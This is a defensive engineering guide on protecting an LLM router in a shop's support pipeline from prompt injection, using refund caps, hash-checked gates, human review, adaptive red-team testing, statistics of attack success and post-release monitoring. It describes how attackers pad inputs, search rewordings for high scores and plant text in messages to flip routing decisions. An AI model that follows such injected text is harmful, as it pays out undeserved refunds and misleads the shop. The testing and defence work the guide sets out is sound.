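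Their remedy splits each request into an instruction that can't contain anything from a tool and a set of values that the receiving planner never reads. Across 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the two-part requests. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without protection, so an attacker who adapts might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

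The shop's router can pass on only the branch, the message number and the account number from the login. If the customer's message mentions an order, the refund system looks the order up and checks who owns it. A human agent still needs to read the customer's message, and can use the message number to open it from the shop's records.

Limiting what passes to the next step hurts performance more when that step relies on wording. Jacob and colleagues found no loss for a shopping agent or a meeting scheduler. But when their bug-fixing agent received only file numbers, line numbers and categories in place of the bug report, the share of bugs it fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%.

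### Acting on the text that was judged

A gate's approval covers only the text it read. If the program shortens a long message for the gate but sends the full version to the next system, an attacker can put the harmful part at the end. The same problem arises if the gate reads a cleaned copy and the next system reads the original, or if somebody can edit a document between the two steps. When a gate approves an AI agent's command to run a script, it approves only the script's name, and the contents can change afterward.

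In COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues protect descriptions of tools and websites with a method that routers can also use. When a user approves a description, the program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. Before each use, it checks the hash again and stops if it differs. A router can store the hash of the exact text it judged, and the next system can refuse anything that doesn't match. This requires another judgement after every edit, even a corrected spelling mistake, and the gate has to read long messages in full or reject them.

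### Capping the refund branch

With 1,000 attempts a day and a 2% success rate, the refund branch as first designed would lose $2,000 a day, or $60,000 in a 30-day month. Now suppose the refund system pays only for a paid, unrefunded order, and pays each account once a month. An attacker with 20 accounts gets at most

`20 accounts × 1 refund × $100 = $2,000 a month`

This calculation doesn't use the router's error rate. If the attacker found a wording that worked every time, the uncapped branch would lose $3 million a month, and the capped one would still lose no more than $2,000. The attacker also has to pay for orders before getting the money back, so the profit is the goods.

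The cap does little if anyone can open an account with a new email address, because an attacker with 600 accounts can again collect $60,000. The shop can count by payment card or delivery address instead, though it will sometimes treat a family as one customer. The system must also check that an order hasn't been refunded and mark it as refunded in a single step. Otherwise an attacker can send 50 requests at once, and all of them may pass the check before the order is marked.

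A cap per account also doesn't stop many people from lying once each. If ten different customers a day falsely report a broken kettle, the shop loses up to $30,000 a month, even though each customer is within the limit. Asking for the kettle back would deter most of them, but it would also burden the 190 honest customers who report a broken product each day.

A daily cap on the shop's total refunds would stop a router that suddenly began to approve everything. The honest claims alone could come to $19,000 a day, so the cap has to be higher than that, and a thief who steals slowly could stay under it. An attacker could also use up the day's total, which would send every later claim to the human queue.

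Routers that choose between models need a cap as well. In the earlier example, a subscriber who sends 900 requests a month and forces all of them to the large model costs the company $18. A limit of 300 large-model answers a month reduces that to $6.60. The typical subscriber uses 180 and wouldn't be affected, but someone who asks more than 300 hard questions in a month would get weaker answers to the rest.

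### When to ask a person

The usual rule is to approve requests that the model scores high, refuse those it scores low, and send the rest to a person. This works for honest mistakes but can miss attacks, because an attacker who searches for injection text keeps the wordings that score highest. The shop should also have a person review cases where more is at stake, such as any claim above $50, and a few chosen at random.

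The shop's agents can't review all 200 daily reports of broken products, because that would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each and they have time for only 50 more messages a day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and Narisetty and colleagues add that an attacker can write text aimed at the reviewer. Showing the agent the customer's original words beside the order record, without the router's answer, helps the agent judge independently. If each account could have only one message waiting, someone who wanted to flood the queue with 100 complaints a day would need about 100 accounts.

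### When the router fails

A router can time out, return an error or receive a message too long to read. If the program doesn't handle these failures explicitly, it may take whichever branch the code reaches. An attacker can cause some of them on purpose, for instance by sending an enormous attachment, so a gate that allows any request it couldn't judge is easy to bypass.

In COBRA, the model that reads the screen must return a value of the expected type or report that it can't see one. After repeated failures, the step stops with an error instead of filling in a guess. A gate on payments or commands should likewise refuse when it gets no valid answer. The shop's router shouldn't default to a refund or the discard folder, and defaulting to the human queue would soon overflow it, since about 417 messages arrive in an average hour. The developer could hold the messages and try again, sending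 only the oldest to staff, though customers would wait longer during an outage.

Refusing isn't always the cautious choice. If a gate screens reports of gas leaks for spam, a failure should let every report through.

### Decisions that no rule can check

The measures described so far work best when the shop has a record to compare with the router's answer. No database field shows whether a comment is abusive, or whether a frightened message is more urgent than a calm one. Developers use language models for these decisions because nobody could write a rule for them. Zingrillo and colleagues ran into this limit in their tests, where two attacks depended on the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post. COBRA checks where a comment goes but can't tell whether it is offensive. Some tasks require untrusted text to drive a consequential action. Narisetty and colleagues call these tasks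 the deepest open problem in this area, and write that nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

Code can still limit the effects of a model's decision. On a support line that handles urgent messages first, the router can set only the reading order, while the program guarantees that a person reads every message within four hours. A wrong answer then delays a message by at most four hours. That may be fine for a software company but far too long for a crisis line, which would need more staff or a shorter limit. A forum can hide a comment instead of deleting it, notify its author and offer an appeal. An advertising network can show a new advertiser's ads to only a few hundred people until a person has looked at the page.

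A developer can also stop one text from influencing decisions about others. In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed format, and a later step combines the answers. An applicant can still inflate their own résumé's score, but can't make the model lower other applicants' scores. However, no single call can compare two candidates directly.

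The program can also limit an injection's effect by combining the model's answers with a median instead of a mean. Jacob and colleagues had a model score every product review from 0 to 10 and used the median, the middle score. Suppose five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and an injection turns one of the 9s into a 0. The mean falls from 8.2 to 6.4, but the median stays at 8. An attacker would have to control more than one review to lower the median, which is possible if reviews are easy to post.

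Some decisions, such as reporting a user to the police over a message, are hard to undo and can't be made by following a rule. A router can send these cases to a person sooner, but the person should decide.

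## Testing a router before and after release

Limits in ordinary code reduce the damage from a wrong decision, but the shop's developer still needs to know how often an attacker can cause one. Published attack success rates come from other models, questions and thresholds, so the developer has to test the shop's own router:

1. Write down the decision that must not flip.
2. Run each test request with and without the injected text.
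3. Count flips in each direction separately.
4. Let the tester adapt to the defences.
5. Fix the number of tries before starting.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or option list.

A testable statement names one branch and one direction of error, such as "a message that only asks where a parcel is must not open the refund branch". The shop also needs a statement for the opposite mistake, such as "text in a product description must not send a complaint to the discard folder". The tester should record the router's answer and the final result separately, because a check in the refund system may stop a payment that the router wrongly requested.

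The developer should choose the threshold using honest, labelled messages and keep it fixed during the attack test. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) shows how a default threshold can fail. Zinner gave decision models a rule and some facts, and asked whether the facts were enough to settle the answer. Clef-flash was the best of the group at ranking answerable cases above unanswerable ones, but it scored all 120 answerable cases below 0.5. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would have refused them all, and it might have looked very resistant to attack simply because it accepted almost nothing.

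### With and without the injected text

Suppose the tester collects 200 messages that don't deserve a refund. The router wrongly sends 6 of them to the refund branch without an injection and 14 with one. The second run alone gives a success rate of 7%, and the difference between the totals gives 4%. Comparing the runs message by message might show that 10 messages moved into the refund branch and 2 moved out. The injection therefore succeeded on 10 of the 194 messages that the router had handled correctly, or 5.2%. The 2 that moved out also matter, because an attacker who wants refusals could build on whatever caused the change.

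Any added text can change the router's answer, so the tester should also try harmless text of the same length as the injected text. Running the unchanged messages twice shows how often the router gives different answers to the same message. The injected text must not change which branch is correct. A false claim that a kettle arrived broken does change it, because the router should respond to that claim. The tester has to try such lies on the checks that run after routing instead.

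Varying the amount of injected text can reveal more than a single comparison. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts found on the company's platform in March that contained text meant to manipulate its detection systems. Cloudflare's researchers then inserted different amounts of such text by hand and measured how this affected several models' classifications. A shop could test the same way whether a length limit would help.

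Many published attack success rates lack a proper baseline. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present RobustJudge, a test framework covering 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 judge models. When a judge compares two responses, RobustJudge counts an attack as successful whenever the judge fails to prefer the reference answer, even if it would have failed without the attack. The strongest attack scored 51.06% on translations, but an attack would score about 50% against a judge that chose at random.

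For judges that score one response at a time, RobustJudge subtracts the change in the text's measured quality from the change in the judge's score and counts any positive result as a successful attack. If junk text lowers the quality of a translation and the judge's score stays the same, that counts as a success. This is a reasonable way to find judges that miss drops in quality, but a yes-or-no gate still makes the same decision if its score hasn't changed. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.82% of the time on this measure, with an average effect of only about 1.2 points out of ten.

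### A tester who adapts

The tester should know whatever a determined attacker could find out, including the question, the options, any warning in the prompt and the kind of detector. If anyone can buy an account with the vendor, the tester should also see the returned probabilities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers didn't know which defence they faced, so their figures may overstate how well the defences work. Adaptive attacks have defeated most of the published defences researchers tried them on.

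The starting collection should include counterfeit policies written for the shop's own question, because Frichette and Al-Kassar steered Jev that way. It should also cover every place where outside text enters. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages, and presents an adaptive method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. For example, a tester could put the same words first in the customer's message and then in an attached invoice. If the wording also changes, the tester can't tell whether the wording or the location made the difference.

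An attack adapted to one router will differ from an attack adapted to another, so it is hard to adapt attacks and isolate a variable in the same run. A developer choosing between two routers should first test both with the same fixed attack texts, which allows a direct comparison. The developer should then search separately for attacks that work on each router, to get a better idea of what a persistent attacker could do.

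If the router reads earlier messages in a thread, the tester needs to try attacks that span several messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested commercial models with both single messages and longer conversations. The models ranked differently in the two tests, so a developer who looked only at the single-message results might have bought a model that did worse in longer conversations.

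Human testers find attacks that automated searches miss, but the results depend on how many attempts they make. In a competition run by Gray Swan, people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents without the user noticing, and every model was hijacked at least once. This doesn't show that the models fail often, because a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has about an 86% chance of failing at least once in 20,000.

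### What zero successes can prove

The number of tries also limits what a good result can prove. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n`

If a router resists all 300 injection attempts, the upper bound p on its failure rate is 0.0099, so it could still fail about 1% of the time. One or two successful injections would raise that bound substantially.

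| Successes in 300 tries | Measured rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

If an attacker sent 1,000 messages a day and 1% succeeded, the refund branch without a cap would cost $1,000 a day. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 failed attacks in a row. At Jev's price, 3,000 requests of 500 tokens each cost about six cents.

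The hard part is writing 3,000 attacks that differ enough to count as separate tests. Three hundred rewordings of one plain command are close to a single attack tried 300 times, so counting them separately in the formula would give far too much confidence. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to methods that nobody thought to include.

### What repeated tries add

An attacker needs only one success. With k independent tries, the chance of at least one is

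`1 − (1 − p)^k`

If each injection attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. A router that resists all 300 attempts in a test could still have a success rate of about 1% per attempt, which would give the same attacker about a 63% chance.

How much an attacker gains from repeated tries depends on whether the tries are independent. Suppose 100 test scenarios are each tried once and two attacks succeed, a rate of 2%. That result is consistent with every scenario having a 2% chance of failing on each try, in which case about 87 of them would fail within 100 tries each. It is also consistent with two scenarios always failing and the other 98 never failing, in which case more tries would change nothing.

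Real models seem to fall between these extremes, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. According to manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem*, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 8% on the first attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 operating a computer.

The tester can avoid the assumption by trying each scenario a fixed number of times and reporting the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. The number has to be set in advance because stopping early can make the router look safer, and continuing until an attack works can make it look worse. A sensible number is the most tries one customer could make before another control stopped them, multiplied by the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly open.

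Some of those tries should change only the input's length. Li and colleagues added irrelevant endings to one flawed response and sent it to PAI-Judge Plus, the stronger version of Alibaba's judging service. The overall score was about 1 out of 10 for inputs of 1,005 and 1,585 characters, and about 8 for an input of 2,000. A tester who stopped at 1,585 characters would have thought the attack didn't work. This was a single response, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

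### Testing again after a change

Changing the prompt can undo a good test result even if the model stays the same. Li and colleagues had four small open models compare translations, using three widely used prompt templates and a fourth that they had optimised. The table shows how often one handwritten attack succeeded.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
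| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Changing the template moved the rate for Llama by 73 percentage points. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the largest effect was 40 points, which is close to the difference between Llama's averages over three attacks (1.1% and 42.8%). No template was safest for every model. Arena-Hard was the best for Llama and by far the worst for Mistral.

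These failure rates have no baseline, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with the attacks. With the Vanilla template, Mistral failed about 40% of the time under all three attacks, which could mean that it was bad at the task. The largest differences between attacks are harder to explain that way. With the Arena-Hard template, Mistral failed 96.3% of the time under one attack but only 1.7% under another, so it could usually recognise the better translation.

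To build the optimised template, Li and colleagues started from Arena-Hard and changed one component at a time, such as the criteria or the request for an explanation, keeping the changes that reduced the attack's success rate. They tuned it on OpenChat with this same attack and one pair of languages. The result worked well on Mistral and Qwen, but on OpenChat itself, over all six language pairs, it did worse than the Arena-Hard template. A developer who tunes a prompt should set aside some test messages and attacks, and judge the final version only on those.

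The optimised template also tells the judge to write its own translation and explain its choice, which a decision model can't do. But decision models are sensitive to wording too. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) compares eight of them on prompt sensitivity, accuracy, delay and cost.

Changing the list of options can also cause new mistakes, even when nobody is attacking the model. Zinner tested four decision models on questions whose correct answer was missing from the list, and all four chose "none of these" every time. Zinner then offered two ways to decline, one for a missing answer and one for insufficient information. When the answer was missing, Microsoft's model and Clef-flash still chose correctly in all 12 cases, but Perplexity's model did so in 9 and Clef in 4. So if the shop adds a fifth branch, the developer should repeat the honest test as well as the attacks.

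The vendor may also change the model, as Microsoft did when it moved Decision-1 from Qwen to Gemma within six weeks. A program that always requests the latest version could switch underlying models overnight. The developer should request a fixed version if the vendor offers one, and test the next version before moving to it.

Small changes in an attack's success rate take many tries to detect. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a tester needs about 1,100 tries on each version of the router to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same attacks on both versions and comparing the results attack by attack usually takes fewer tries.

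### When most alarms are false

A detector needs a different test, because its usefulness depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the shop's detector catches 99% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. With 10 hostile messages among 10,000, the daily alarms are

`10 × 0.99 + 9,990 × 0.01 = 9.9 + 99.9 = 109.8`

Only 9.9 of the about 110 alarms a day, or 9%, are real. Checking them all would take more than twice the time the shop's agents can spare. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alarm every ten days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 20 alarms a day, half of them real.

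Detectors can be much worse than this on honest text. In RobustJudge's translation tests, the detector with the best overall balance between security and usefulness was a language model asked whether the input contained an attack. It accepted only two-thirds of honest inputs, and a perplexity filter accepted 43%. At the same error rate, the language model detector would flag about 3,330 of the shop's honest messages a day.

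The shop can reduce the work by checking only the messages that the router sends to the refund branch. If 200 honest messages a day go there, along with 2% of the 10 hostile ones, the same detector raises about two alarms a day. Only about 9% of these are real, but staff can check them all, and each real one lets them stop a payment. The shop would, however, learn less about attempts that the router handled correctly.

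A developer comparing detectors should first adjust their thresholds so that they raise the same number of false alarms on the shop's honest messages. Otherwise, a detector that flags more of everything will seem better at catching attacks. This applies to decision models as well as ordinary filters. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares the safety performance, cost and delay of Jev with those of guardrails (filters that check a model's inputs and outputs) from the software company Red Hat. A shop can also compare false alarms per 10,000 honest messages.

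### Confidence under attack

Suppose a calibration test on ordinary traffic covers 1,000 messages that the router scored above 0.9 for a refund, and 950 of them deserved one. An attacker then sends 20 messages that also score above 0.9 but don't deserve a refund. The share of correct answers falls from 95% to 93%. Few people would notice that drop, although the router was wrong about all 20 of the attacker's messages.

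The attacker reaches that group by trying many rewordings of a request and keeping the one that scores highest. Assume that each rewording shifts the request's raw score by a random amount, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. A request that starts 1 point below even odds has a probability of 0.27. The best of 100 rewordings will typically gain about 2.5 points, raising the probability to about 0.82. The best of 1,000 gains about 3.2 points, raising it to 0.90. No single rewording has to be an obvious attack. The model's probabilities could be well calibrated for messages that people write once and send, yet still be wrong for the best of 1,000 rewordings.

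To test for this, the developer can run an ordinary calibration test on attacked messages alone, without honest traffic, by grouping them by score and calculating the share of correct answers in each group. The test should include the texts that an adaptive search kept. Their share of wrong answers above the threshold matters most, because the program acts on those answers. In the *S1-EC* experiments on Jev, about four in five of the wrong decisions caused by adapted text came with high confidence.

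The scores also show near misses. The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) turns a probability back into a difference in raw score. If the strongest injection raises the probability of a yes for an undeserved request from 0.27 to 0.80, the difference rises from −1.0 to 1.4. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 requires 2.2, so the test records no flip, but the attacker needs only 0.8 more points. Two routers with no flips can therefore have very different margins. Jev's rounding makes extreme scores less useful for measuring these margins.

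### What to log when the model gives no reasons

Rao points out that decision models leave no decision traces or logs, so the program around the router has to create them. For each decision, the shop should store:

- the exact text that the router received, after any cleaning or shortening
- the version of the question, the options and the threshold
- the model's name and version
- the probability of every option, including the losing ones
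- the branch taken, and the result of each check in ordinary code
- what happened later, such as a returned kettle, a complaint or a correction by staff

Ten thousand messages a day, each about 2,000 characters long, add only around 20 megabytes to the log. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, because the log will contain names, addresses and whatever else customers write. The shop should set a date for deleting the text and limit who can read it. The scores would also help an attacker. An employee who asks a language model to summarise the log gives that model every injection the shop has received.

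The log can partly make up for the missing reasons. An investigator can remove one sentence at a time from a stored message, send each version to the same model, and see which removal changes the answer. A 20-sentence message takes 21 requests, which together cost less than a twentieth of a cent at Jev's price. This method can fail if two sentences each suffice to cause the wrong answer, because removing either one leaves the other in place. It also requires the old version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

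### Planted requests and shifts between branches

After release, the developer can send test messages through the live router from accounts that look ordinary, with the refund system set not to pay them. If the test messages are attacks that the router currently resists, any success is a reason to investigate. If a change by the vendor made 10% of such attacks work, 50 test messages would have a 99.5% chance of revealing it on the first day, and 20 would have an 88% chance.

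The shop should also plant honest messages, including some that the router must not discard, because otherwise only the customer would notice if the router wrongly discarded one. A few planted messages in the human queue would also show whether tired staff notice a suspicious claim. The developer has to replace the attacks from time to time, or the tests will measure resistance only to older methods.

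Monitoring the share of messages in each branch takes almost no work, but it catches only large attacks. If the refund branch normally receives 200 of the day's 10,000 messages, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 14, and an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at about 242. An attacker who sends 1,000 messages with a 2% success rate adds 20 refunds, which brings the total to about 220 and doesn't set off the alarm. Real traffic varies more because of sales, holidays and faulty batches of products, so the threshold would have to be even higher.

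The same attack is easier to see when activity is counted separately for smaller groups of accounts. If accounts less than a week old normally receive four refunds a day, 20 more would stand out. The 1,000 extra messages would also stand out, and so would several hundred nearly identical messages, which attackers tend to send while searching for text that works. An attacker can spread the attempts over older accounts and many days, but that takes more time and money.

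The share is more informative for a router that chooses between language models. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 requests a month, gadgets on a tenth of the traffic raise the large model's share from 20% to 28%. Chance would move a day's share by less than one percentage point. An unusually hard set of questions could cause the same rise, so the company should check whether the small model can answer a sample of the redirected questions.

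### Withdrawing a branch quickly

When an alarm is real, the shop needs to close the affected branch without stopping the other three or waiting for a software release. Each branch should have a switch in ordinary code, outside the router, that an employee on duty can use at any hour. Before launch, the developer should test the switch and decide where messages will go while the branch is closed.

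If the shop closed the refund branch and sent refund messages to staff, the backlog would grow by 150 messages a day. The shop could instead keep accepting refund requests but wait 48 hours before paying. This delay is useful even in normal times, because staff can cancel pending refunds once they discover an attack.

An automatic switch reacts faster than a person, but an attacker could trigger it to block honest customers' refunds. The program could close the branch for an hour and alert someone, who decides whether to reopen it. A longer automatic closure makes more sense for a branch that changes account details, since customers can usually wait a day to change an email address.

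Closing the branch doesn't correct earlier decisions. The shop can use the log to search for earlier messages with the same wording, check which led to payments, and find honest complaints that the router discarded. It should then add the successful attack and several variations to the test collection, and keep the branch closed until the changed router has passed the whole test again.
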